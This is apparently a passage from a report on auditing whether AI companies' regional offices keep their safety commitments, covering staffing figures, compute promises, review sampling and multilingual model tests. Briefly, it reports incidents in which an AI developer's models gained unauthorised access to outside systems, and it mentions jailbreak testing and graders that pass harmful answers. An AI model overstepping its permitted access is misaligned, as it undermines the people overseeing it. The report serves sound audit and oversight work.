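Party members can often vote on what their party does. The Political Party Database's *IPD Indices Detailed Explanation of Construction* (2016) gives a score of 1.00 where all members take part in a decision, 0.75 where delegates from local parties do, and 0.50 where delegates from regional parties do. Local parties may also write their own policy. According to Brown (2017), 74% of state Republican parties and 65% of state Democratic parties have a written platform separate from the national one, as do a substantial minority of county parties. An AI company's staff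 get no such vote on its safety framework, and a regional office that published a rival version would face consequences. This keeps the written policy uniform, but staff may have no chance to point out, before a rule takes effect, that it would not work in their country.

Party branches and company offices also work for different rewards. A local party and its national leaders both want to win elections, though they may disagree about how. Nearly half of the rural Democratic chairs told Shea and Jacobs that a connection to the national party hurt their local candidates. In a company, a regional office and head office both want sales, and a safety commitment restrains both, so head office may find it easy to agree with an office that wants to launch early.

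Much of a party branch's work is public. Its volunteers knock on doors, and anyone who reads a ballot can see whether it found a candidate. In one survey, 64% of rural Democratic chairs said that local races frequently or almost always went uncontested, and a researcher could check that. The public has no such way to find out that a firm's office skipped a safety review. A customer in São Paulo who opens a new voice feature, for example, can't tell whether anyone tested it in Portuguese.

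More people can inspect a party's local branch than a company's office. Rival parties, journalists and academics can all watch a local campaign, and many countries require parties to disclose their finances. In a company, the people who can demand to see a review record are mostly head office and its auditors, and sometimes a regulator or a court. However, company leaders have much more authority over how their offices behave than party leaders have over local branches.

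### Does the power to give orders produce compliance?

A company can fire a manager who disobeys, but that threat makes it more likely than a party to keep its promises only if head office can find out what she did and wants to act on it.

The earlier formula for the expected loss from skipping a check, pF, assumed that head office punishes every breach it finds. If q is the chance that it does so, the expected loss becomes pqF. Here are some invented values for a company office and a party branch, each of which would gain 1.5 by breaking a rule:

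| | p | q | F | Expected loss | Better off complying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company office, conduct hidden | 5% | 50% | 40 | 1 | No |
| Party branch, conduct public | 50% | 50% | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Company office, regular inspection | 20% | 50% | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| Company office, regular inspection, head office rarely punishes | 20% | 10% | 40 | 0.8 | No |

The company can punish five times as hard as the party, yet its office breaks the rule in two of the three cases. These numbers show only that authority alone is not enough to make an office follow a rule. They don't measure how often real companies resemble each row.

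The case in the last row is the hardest for an outsider to detect. Suppose a regional office signs the company's largest customer of the year without finishing the usage-policy check. Head office knows, but it has already told investors about the contract. It could dismiss the manager but may promote her instead. An auditor can get some idea of q by asking when head office last cancelled a sale or withheld a bonus for a safety reason.

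Evidence from outside AI also supports this. Kostova and Roth found that locations under the same parent company differed in how fully they adopted its practice. The Obama campaign could train its workers and tell them what to say, but that did not make them see voters' concerns accurately.

Still, authority greatly helps a head office that wants compliance. It can block unreviewed launches, read an office's records without asking, and replace a manager who resists. The national committees that Roscoe and Shea and Jacobs describe have no comparable power over a county chair. But an auditor needs evidence that the company uses this authority.

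Some companies cannot give such orders. In a large professional partnership, the partners own the business and may elect its leaders, much as a party's local committees choose the people above them. An acquired company may keep its own managers and launch process for years, sometimes because the buyer promised to leave it alone. A franchise outlet is a separate business, and the brand's owner can enforce only what the contract says.

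An AI developer with a strict hierarchy among its own staff may still have units that resemble party branches if it has bought a start-up or sells through local resellers. The auditor should read the contract before the organisation chart, because a formally independent unit can still be under strong control. A franchise contract, for example, may give the brand's owner the right to visit without notice and to close an outlet that fails, so the outlet could face closer inspection than a regional office that the company owns outright.

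### Which party measures carry over?

Janda (1983), in *Cross-National Measures of Party Organizations and Organizational Theory*, pointed out that most organisation theory came from studies of business firms, and might have little relevance to voluntary bodies such as parties. Measures that travel in the opposite direction need similar care. Some of them work for an AI company's units almost unchanged, while others need a narrower definition or a replacement:

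| Measure for a party branch | Use for an AI company's unit |
|---|---|
| Are all the officers' posts filled? | Works well, if the post is a named owner for safety reviews |
| Is there a permanent office? | Weak, since the office may contain only sales staff |
| How many paid staff are there? | Useful only for people with time set aside for safety work |
| How large is the budget? | Useful only if safety money is separate from sales money |
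| How often is the branch in contact with the level above? | Useful if the contact concerns reviews and incidents, not sales targets |
| How much campaigning does it do? | Needs replacing with a count of safety work, such as reviews finished before launch |
| How many votes does it win? | Needs replacing with tests of the released product; revenue is no substitute |

Vacancies are a particularly good measure because they are easy to check and hard to explain away. Willbanks and Shepherd, in a 2025 study cited by Shea and Jacobs, found that roughly 20% of rural counties had no local Democratic chair, while about 4% had no Republican one. Counties without an active Democratic committee also had lower turnout and a Democratic vote share up to eight points lower. The vacancies may partly result from the party's weakness there as well as contribute to it. An auditor of an AI company could ask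 each regional office who is responsible for pre-release reviews and count the offices that cannot give a name. Those offices probably have nobody doing the reviews, though a name doesn't prove that the person does them.

Activity is the measure most likely to mislead. A party branch that knocks on more doors is doing what the party wants, even if this doesn't always win votes. But a field team that signs more customers to meet the company's sales plan may have less time for the work its safety commitment requires. Suppose the Brazilian office has one reviewer, with 400 hours each quarter to check how new customers intend to use the system. She has 40 hours per customer if the office signs 10 that quarter, but only 10 hours per customer if it signs 40.

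## What do staffing and resource figures show?

A reviewer has less time for each customer when her office signs more of them, so an auditor needs to compare the number of reviewers with their workload. This comparison can also show that an office's claims can't be true. Suppose two people in the Brazilian office each work 400 hours a quarter and spend 40% of that time on pre-release reviews. Together they have 2 × 0.4 × 400 = 320 hours for reviews. If a proper review takes 80 hours, they can finish four a quarter. That covers only half the releases if the office makes eight that require review.

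In general, review coverage can't exceed

nfH / (Rh),

where n is the number of reviewers, f the share of their time they spend on reviews, H the hours each works, R the number of releases requiring review, and h the hours a proper review takes. If the Brazilian office reports 100% coverage, either it is rushing its reviews or people it hasn't counted are helping.

### What to count

The most basic figure is the number of people with time set aside for safety work. An auditor should break it down by office, language and product, because a company with 300 safety staff may have nobody who can review a voice feature in Portuguese. The auditor should also ask how senior these people are, whom they report to, and who can overrule them when they want to stop a release. Even in a large safety team, a reviewer is in a weak position if her boss runs the product under review.

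A safety team's budget and computing power (access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models) also matter. An auditor can compare how much computing power the team requested with how much it received.

Each figure then has to be compared with another: reviewers with releases, moderators with users or complaints, and a safety team's computing power with the company's total. Both numbers have to cover the same place and period. Dividing a company's worldwide moderators by its Australian users, for example, would make it look far better staffed than it is.

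### Four AI companion services

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has collected unusually detailed figures. For *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, it questioned four fairly small companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. Their answers describe each service worldwide from July to September 2025, not an Australian office.

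Character.AI reported 37 trust and safety staff, who deal with harmful content and users who break the rules. They were 11 contracted moderators, 5 employed moderators, 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. Chai reported 6.5, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Chub AI and Nomi reported no dedicated safety staff and no moderators, though Nomi told eSafety that its seven staff spent some time on safety.

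These numbers depend on how each company counted its staff. Character.AI would have 26 safety staff without its contractors, or 34.5 if each of the five engineers counted as half a person. Chai's total of 6.5 suggests that it counted some people as fractions, so the two totals may not be comparable.

eSafety also asked which models each service checked for harmful material. A service may use several models, for instance one for text and another for images. The first three rows of this table give the share of a service's models that had no such check:

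| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts unchecked for new child abuse material | 0% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Users' prompts unchecked for self-harm | 0% | 22% | 100% | 50% |
| Models' outputs unchecked for new child abuse material | 0% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
| Models red-teamed | All | All | Some | Some |

Chub AI's 89% covers every model whose outputs eSafety expected the company to check. Instead of checking outputs, the company chose models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. Its only check on prompts for new child abuse material was a list of banned words. Chai's 11% was a model hosted by an outside partner, which checked users' prompts but not the model's answers.

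The services with safety staff left a smaller share of their models unchecked than those without. Chai's lead over Nomi partly reflects how the models were counted, because eSafety did not expect prompt checks on a third of Chai's models. About a third of Chai's other models had no such check, the same share as at Nomi for new child abuse material. The comparison also covers only four companies, and Character.AI, the largest, may simply have had more money for everything. Staff numbers were a poor guide to some other measures. Chai red-teamed all its models but took no action against users below its own minimum age. Nomi, which had no dedicated safety staff, permanently banned such users and said that it had held back models that failed red-teaming for self-harm. None of the four companies had robust age checks.

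The companies supplied all of this information, and eSafety did not run technical tests to verify it. eSafety's published account also gives inconsistent figures for Nomi. The share of Nomi's models with no output check for self-harm is 17% in one place and 83% in another. For pornography, the shares are 33% and 67%. An auditor would have to go back to Nomi to find out which figures are right.

Character.AI had almost six times as many safety staff as Chai, but it also had about five times as many users in an eSafety survey of Australian children aged 10 to 17 (5% had used Character.AI and 1% had used Chai). By this rough measure, the two had similar numbers of safety staff relative to users. eSafety thought that even Character.AI had few safety staff for the number of people reported to be using it.

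Complaints are a less reliable comparison, because a ratio based on confirmed reports can make the least supervised service look the safest. Character.AI confirmed 5,333 user reports about child abuse material, self-harm and pornography in the three months, or about 333 for each of its 16 moderators, while Nomi confirmed four. A report counted only if the company confirmed that it showed a breach of its terms of service, and a service with no moderators will probably confirm few. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography, so pornography couldn't breach them.

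According to eSafety, after it questioned the companies, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat from its version for under-18s, while Chub AI withdrew from Australia. For a company without safety staff, leaving a country may be cheaper than hiring the people needed to meet its rules.

### How a worldwide figure can hide a region

Few companies have published staff figures for individual regions. An older example from social media shows what such figures can add. In 2023, eSafety used its legal powers to ask X Corp. about staffing at Twitter, now called X, before and after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's answers. In this table, the rows for moderators add employees and contractors together:

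| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, worldwide | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety, Asia-Pacific | 111 | 61 | −45% |
| Trust and safety, Australia | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| Moderators, worldwide | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |
| Moderators, Asia-Pacific | 2,053 | 1,895 | −8% |
| Public policy, worldwide | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Public policy, Australia | 3 | 0 | −100% |

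X's trust and safety staff fell by 30% worldwide and by 45% in Asia-Pacific. The region had under 3% of these staff, so even large cuts there barely change the worldwide figure. If X had dismissed all 111 people in the region and made the same cuts elsewhere, the worldwide fall would have been 31%.

However, Asia-Pacific lost a smaller share of its moderators than the world as a whole did. The two rows for trust and safety staff may also count different kinds of people. The 111 in Asia-Pacific can't include the region's 2,053 moderators, but the worldwide 4,062 might include all 2,720 moderators. If it does, the number of other safety staff worldwide fell from 1,342 to 493, or 63%, a larger share than Asia-Pacific lost. An auditor should settle what each row includes before drawing any conclusion about regions.

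An outsider who counted only X's employees would greatly overestimate its loss of moderators. Contractors made up 96% of its moderators before the sale, and their number fell by 12%, while the number of employed moderators fell by 52%.

The figures for X's public policy staff in Australia, which fell from three to zero, are clearer. Percentages are of little use with numbers this small, but it is easy to understand and check whether a company has any such staff in the country.

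Meanwhile, users' reports of hateful conduct in Australia rose from about 3,100 a day before the sale to about 3,800 a day after it. Twitter's median time to respond to these reports rose from 10 to 12 hours for public posts and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. Staff cuts would be expected to slow responses, but they may not be the only cause, because X changed much else in those months. eSafety also found that X's first answers did not comply with its legal notice, and X later supplied information it had left out.

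### Moderators by language

A fully staffed office can still have nobody who reads its customers' language. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, makes it possible to look for such gaps because companies use its standard forms to report how many moderators they have for each language. Companies had to publish the first reports in a common format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

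Most of the findings so far concern social media. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators six platforms reported for each language with separate estimates of how much people posted in it. Smaller platforms left millions of EU users with no moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

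Comparing moderator numbers with the amount of content is important because a raw count would favour large languages. If a platform has 200 moderators for a language with 10 million posts a day and 20 for one with 500,000, the first has 20 moderators per million daily posts and the second has 40, so the smaller team is better staffed for its workload. But a language with no moderators has nobody to read a complaint, however few posts it has. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, found limited capacity for smaller languages when it compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube.

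AI developers now also report under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists human moderation resources among the required disclosures, with the data in separate spreadsheets. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers its chatbot, Claude.ai, and states that the required forms do not always suit such a service. Both companies offer their services in the EU through Irish subsidiaries, but the reports cover moderation across the EU, not the safety staff of a Dublin office.

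Moderators also do a different job at an AI company. On a social network they mostly judge what users post, but much of a chatbot's harmful content comes from the model itself. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, AI models that look for particular kinds of rule-breaking during a conversation. A company that uses them may need fewer moderators without being any less careful, so an auditor who compares only its headcount with a social network's could judge it unfairly.

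Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025. The company said that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of the automated decisions were accurate. If these rates apply to all 112 million removals, the systems made about 105 million of them and got about 2.5 million wrong. Making that many decisions by hand would take a very large staff, but even correcting the mistakes would take a lot of people.

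Accuracy on removals also leaves out the harmful material that a system missed. An overall rate can hide poor accuracy in one language, just as a total headcount can hide thin staffing in one region. If a classifier is 98% accurate in the languages used in 95% of conversations and 60% accurate in the language used in the other 5%, its overall accuracy is still 96%. An auditor should therefore ask for accuracy by language wherever a company says that automation has replaced moderators.

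### Promised computing power

Safety research needs computing power as well as people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. A new Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, was to do the main research, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

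The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that leaders routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

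OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that the company had to keep raising the level of its safety work, and described an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken the promise by then, because one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. If the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 amounts to 100 units, and each year's share arrives evenly, the amounts due after ten months would be:

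| Reading of the promise | Units due after ten months |
|---|---|
| 20 units every year for four years | 16.7 |
| 5 units a year for four years | 4.2 |
| 1 unit a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year | 0.8 |

A team that had received 4.5 units would be far behind on the first reading and ahead on the other two. The promise also covered work by other teams, so an auditor would need to know how much computing power those teams had used on the same problem. The 20% referred to a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold, the promised 20 units would be only 4% of it.

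The refused requests are therefore better evidence than the missing percentage. On any of these readings, OpenAI had promised much more computing power for the problem than the main team researching it had received, and leaders still refused the team's requests. They may have had good reasons in particular cases, since every research group wants more chips. But routine refusals suggest that safety research had a low priority in practice. An auditor can collect such evidence at any AI company by asking for a list of requests showing each decision and who made it.

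Having a senior leader seems to have helped the team get computing power, but not enough to prevent a shortage. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence at the company to argue successfully for the team's share of computing power. Five of them said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when he voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his place on the board. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, when one of its leaders was a co-founder of the company.

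Altman has since given a more personal explanation of why so many safety researchers left. In a New Yorker profile quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI-safety work. Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't show whether OpenAI provided the computing power.

### When staff move between teams

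Counting teams can be as misleading as counting people. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) found in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agreed on much of how the work was organized. Senior staff in existing teams were responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI said its research leaders in these areas all reported to its head of safety.

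Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the number of safety staff may not have changed, but who considers all the risks together may have. Constantin wrote that no single team now saw all the risks, whereas OpenAI's answer implies that the head of safety does. An auditor could test this by choosing a recent model and asking who compared its biological, cyber and other risks before release, and whether that person could have stopped the release.

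Companies can also move staff towards safety work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, states that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, before the July incidents in which the company found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

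This is Anthropic's own account, but it is useful because it covers product groups, not just the company as a whole. The pause in new features also makes the priority more believable, since the company gave up something it could have sold. However, without the total number of product engineers, readers can't tell what share of them the 150 made up.

The length of the move matters as much as its size. If all 150 engineers had stayed for two months, they would have contributed 25 years of work, as much as a permanent team of 25 does every year. A temporary move suits a job that can be finished, such as replacing old systems, but is less suited to continuing work, because new releases and customers keep arriving after the engineers have gone back.

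Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic described similar continuing work on reinforcement learning environments, the exercises in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Staff were creating new environments faster than the company's systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each, and problems began to build up faster than the company could fix them. In April, Anthropic imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it used to train its production models. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

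A review team can fall behind without losing any staff. If it can clear 50 flagged items a week and the monitors flag 60, the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 130 after a quarter. Headcount doesn't change, so an auditor should also ask for the size of the backlog. Even a small backlog can be a problem if reviewers keep it small by dismissing items too quickly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

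Even a large safety effort can leave out the area where the next failure happens. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier security and monitoring work had left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

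## What do activity records and outside tests show?

Anthropic's backlog of flagged environments grew even though the company had staff and working monitors. An auditor therefore also needs records of the work itself, which show whether and when an office reviewed its releases and whether anything changed as a result. Like the figures eSafety collected, these records come from the company being examined, so it helps to compare them with outside tests.

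### Records to collect from each office

Six records cover most of what an auditor needs, but a unit can make any of them look better without doing more safety work:

| Record | How a unit can game it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Leave launches out of the log, or call them "pilots" that need no review | App-store updates, customer notices and bills, which show launches the log leaves out |
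| Days between review and release | Sign the form before the product is finished | Whether the product changed after the review |
| Share of reviews that changed or stopped a release | Count trivial edits as changes | What changed, and what it cost the product group |
| Exceptions granted | Rewrite the local procedure so that a launch no longer needs an exception | Earlier versions of the procedure |
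| Overdue corrections | Move the deadline, or close the finding as an "accepted risk" | The original deadline, and whether the flaw is still there |
| Concerns raised and resolved | Discourage people from raising concerns, or close them without an answer | What the people who raised them remember |

The second record is the number of days from the end of the review to the release. A negative number means the product launched before the review ended. If the number is repeatedly zero, staff are probably signing the forms on launch day as a formality. If it is very large, the product may have changed substantially since the review. An average can hide late reviews, because one finished 30 days before release and another finished 30 days after it average to zero.

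The third record is the hardest to interpret, because reviews that never change a release may mean that teams are careful or that the review is a formality. Suppose two offices each review 100 releases in a year and change none of them. In the first, engineers fix problems before the reviewer sees the product, and 2 of the 100 releases later cause harm. In the second, the reviewer approves everything, and 20 of the 100 later cause harm. The two offices have identical review records and differ only in their incident records.

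An auditor can test reviewers without waiting for incidents. With head office's permission, she could slip ten old releases with known serious flaws into a reviewer's normal work, after making sure that none of them could launch again. A careful reviewer should find most of the flaws. A high share of releases changed in review isn't necessarily a good sign, because product groups may have stopped checking their own work and left everything to the reviewer.

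### How many releases to check

Auditors rarely have time to read every review, so they take a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 60 releases at random and finds a review for each one. She may want to conclude that the company reviews everything, but if a share p of all releases lacks a review, the chance of finding no gap among 60 is

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

If a company skips 2% of its reviews, 60 random checks have about a 30% chance of finding none missing. If it skips 5%, the chance falls to just under 5%. An auditor who finds none missing can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate much above 5%, but not a lower one. Statisticians use the 3/n rule as a shortcut for this calculation. After n random checks with no failures, the true rate could still be about 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

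The rule applies only to the releases the auditor sampled from. If all 60 came from headquarters, where she would expect the rule to work best, she has learned nothing about any other office.

A random sample of the whole company has a similar problem. In the earlier example, the Brazilian office made 20 releases and missed five reviews. If the company made 1,000 releases in total and reviewed all but those five, company-wide coverage would be 99.5%, although the Brazilian figure is 75%. A random sample of 60 releases would include about one from Brazil and would have a 73% chance of missing all five failures.

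The solution is to draw a separate sample from each office. This table shows how high an office's rate of missing reviews could still be, with 95% confidence, if the auditor finds none:

| Releases checked in one office | Rate of missing reviews could still be |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 6 | 39% |

The 3/n rule is too rough for the last two rows, where it gives 30% and 50%. All four figures are for an office with many more releases than the auditor checks. For a small office like the Brazilian one, checking all 20 releases is simpler.

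Checking 60 releases in each of 20 offices would mean reading 1,200 reviews, so an auditor may want larger samples where launch bonuses are high and smaller ones elsewhere. To get a company-wide rate, she multiplies each office's rate by its share of all releases and adds the results. She should also pick the releases herself, since an office that picks its own will send its best work.

### Why a single score misleads

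A scorecard often combines several measures into one number, and the method can decide which office looks safer. Suppose an auditor scores two offices from 0 to 1 on staff, resources and activity:

| | Staff | Resources | Activity | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| Office B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

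Office A does almost no reviews, yet it has the higher mean because its high scores for staff and budget offset its low score for reviews. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, penalises a very low score much more heavily. The minimum reflects only the worst score, so Office A could dismiss most of its reviewers, cutting its staff score to 0.2, and still have a minimum of 0.1. It is best to publish the three scores separately.

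The right way to combine scores across offices depends on the commitment. If offices differ in how well they block fraud, an average weighted by each office's number of users gives a fair idea of the total harm. But a thief who wants the model's weights needs only one badly guarded office, so for security the worst score matters most.

### What companies publish

In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. It also counted more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", meaning uses that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights.

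These large numbers don't show what share of the Microsoft releases that needed a review got one. The company's chapter on releases doesn't say how many needed a review, or what share of reviews changed or stopped a release. It is also unclear what the 2,500 are, because Microsoft describes them in one place as releases it assessed and in another as cases that staff submitted for guidance. The work involved could vary widely too. Doing 2,500 reviews in a year would take 125 people if each review took 80 hours, as in the earlier Brazilian example, but only about six if each took four hours.

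None of these counts is broken down by regional office, but nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases, or roughly 135, were custom systems for particular customers, which is the kind of work field teams do. Nearly 21% of those were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. So at least some field work reaches central review, though there is no way to tell how much doesn't.

Microsoft also describes the staff who are supposed to apply its policy across the business. A council of corporate vice-presidents, including some from sales, meets every quarter. Division-level leaders work under them, alongside the "champions" in product groups whom the company described in 2023. An auditor would want to know how many champions each office has and how much working time they are given for the role. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of its business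 conduct training, which features responsible AI prominently, but people can complete a course without changing how they work.

Microsoft staff now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software uses the answers to decide which requirements apply. This should save time on minor launches, and Microsoft has added quality checks. But if a team answers wrongly, a risky product could face too few requirements and still count as reviewed. An auditor's sample should therefore include plenty of releases that the software rated as low risk.

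Microsoft's case studies are more informative than its totals. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator, staff found that it might add children to a scene when the user hadn't asked for them, as with the prompt "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. The third record in the table should capture this sort of change, because it made the product slightly worse for some users. However, Microsoft chose the example, so it doesn't show how often testing leads to such changes.

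Another case shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on a single log. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million security records. It found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault.

Anthropic has disclosed some lapses under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that it had finished one set of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

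The second lapse seems more serious, because a test that underestimates a model could lead the company to apply weaker safeguards than it needs, while a three-day delay probably made little difference. The disclosure is still some evidence that Anthropic compared its work with its written rules. But admitting minor faults does a company little harm, and outsiders can't tell whether there were other lapses. The lapses concern the central testing of models, so they provide no information about regional offices or field teams.

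### Testing a company's reporting line

An outsider can sometimes find out whether a procedure works by trying to use it. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, did this with corporate integrity hotlines, which let people report misconduct or ask for advice about it. He sent nearly 250 firms four inquiries each, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each inquiry asked the firm how to respond.

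In an earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), a fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle on their phone, web or e-mail hotline. Some lines were disconnected, some e-mails bounced, and some links led to the wrong website. Thirteen percent of firms explicitly discouraged callers from staying anonymous. Firms with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to discourage anonymity, as were firms that Soltes predicted would have weak internal controls.

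More than 90% of firms answered the hotline inquiries in good time, and most asked for more details before giving advice. In the bribery inquiry, however, firms with predicted control weaknesses tended to say the conduct could go ahead without first asking for more information, a problem that response times alone would not have revealed.

A prompt reply doesn't show that anyone investigated. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a home security company whose ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager wrote that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the allegations that contained usable information. In one case, the company received more than seven calls over two years about a scheme that cost it over $100,000. The loss might have been only $7,000 if the company had followed up on the first call.

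Soltes tested whole firms and studied ordinary corporate misconduct, so his percentages shouldn't be applied to AI developers' offices, but his method would transfer easily. An auditor could send each office a question in the local language, such as whether a team may launch a voice feature before its Portuguese review is complete, and record whether anyone answered, how long it took and whether the answer was right. Four questions to each of ten offices would require only 40 messages. Since the test involves some deception and takes up staff time, a senior person at head office should approve it and keep it secret from the offices.

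This kind of test costs much less than a full audit, and there may be nobody doing it yet. Soltes pointed out that regulators had historically not checked whether hotlines worked and that auditors traditionally were not responsible for checking. He suggested that the FBI could run a similar test by calling a hotline.

### Testing models in several languages

Outsiders can also test the models a company has released, without examining its procedures. In 2025, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Both models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

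The full English test had 699 prompts, although testing in some languages used only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Some larger problems again didn't show in the averages. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to jailbreaks only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English wasn't always the safest language. One model's privacy score was about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and the other model's was about 14% lower.

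A third model also graded the answers from this test, and its grades differed from the annotators' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. An office checking its own product could therefore run every required test, get a good score from an automated grader and still release a product that helps criminals in the local language.

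Vij and colleagues caution that most results came from a single run and that most languages had few annotators. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where local law meant that some of the supposedly malicious requests no longer made sense as tests.

Another joint exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools rather than just answering questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model passed an average of about 46% of tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another about 23%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only one of the models showed this difference, and there was no consistent pattern by language.

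A model could fail a task by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools, so these pass rates don't measure the share of tasks it handled safely. In English, it failed to carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks. Translation errors also sometimes broke the tools. Each result for a model and language rested on only 156 tasks. At a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

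Outsiders can also recruit local people as testers. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a challenge organised by Singapore in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to draw stereotypes out of language models in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times. The failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, but the results give developers many specific failures to fix.

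However, local testers don't always control the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the three joint exercises that the network of institutes has published. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues note that this division of work doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. If it couldn't, it would have to rely on others to find out whether a developer had fixed a problem in Kiswahili.

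### What a regional difference reveals about an office

If an outside test found that a voice assistant refused 90% of fraudulent requests in English but only 70% in Brazilian Portuguese, people in Brazil would have weaker protection, whatever the reason. But the test wouldn't show that the Brazilian office had neglected its review. Head office might have trained the model on too little Portuguese or installed a filter that works well only in English. The Brazilian office might even have found the problem, asked for a delay and been overruled.

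The 2025 joint tests can't settle this kind of question, because no regional office had any part in what the institutes tested. The institutes ran the models themselves, without the filters or instructions that an office might add for its own market. A good result would be just as hard to interpret, because head office might have made the assistant work equally well in both languages without any help from the Brazilian office.

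A better test compares two offices that serve the same language. Imagine that a company's offices in Lisbon and São Paulo each adapt the same model, and that an auditor can test it before and after they do so. These are invented results for the share of fraudulent requests refused, using the same Portuguese prompts:

| | Lisbon | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|
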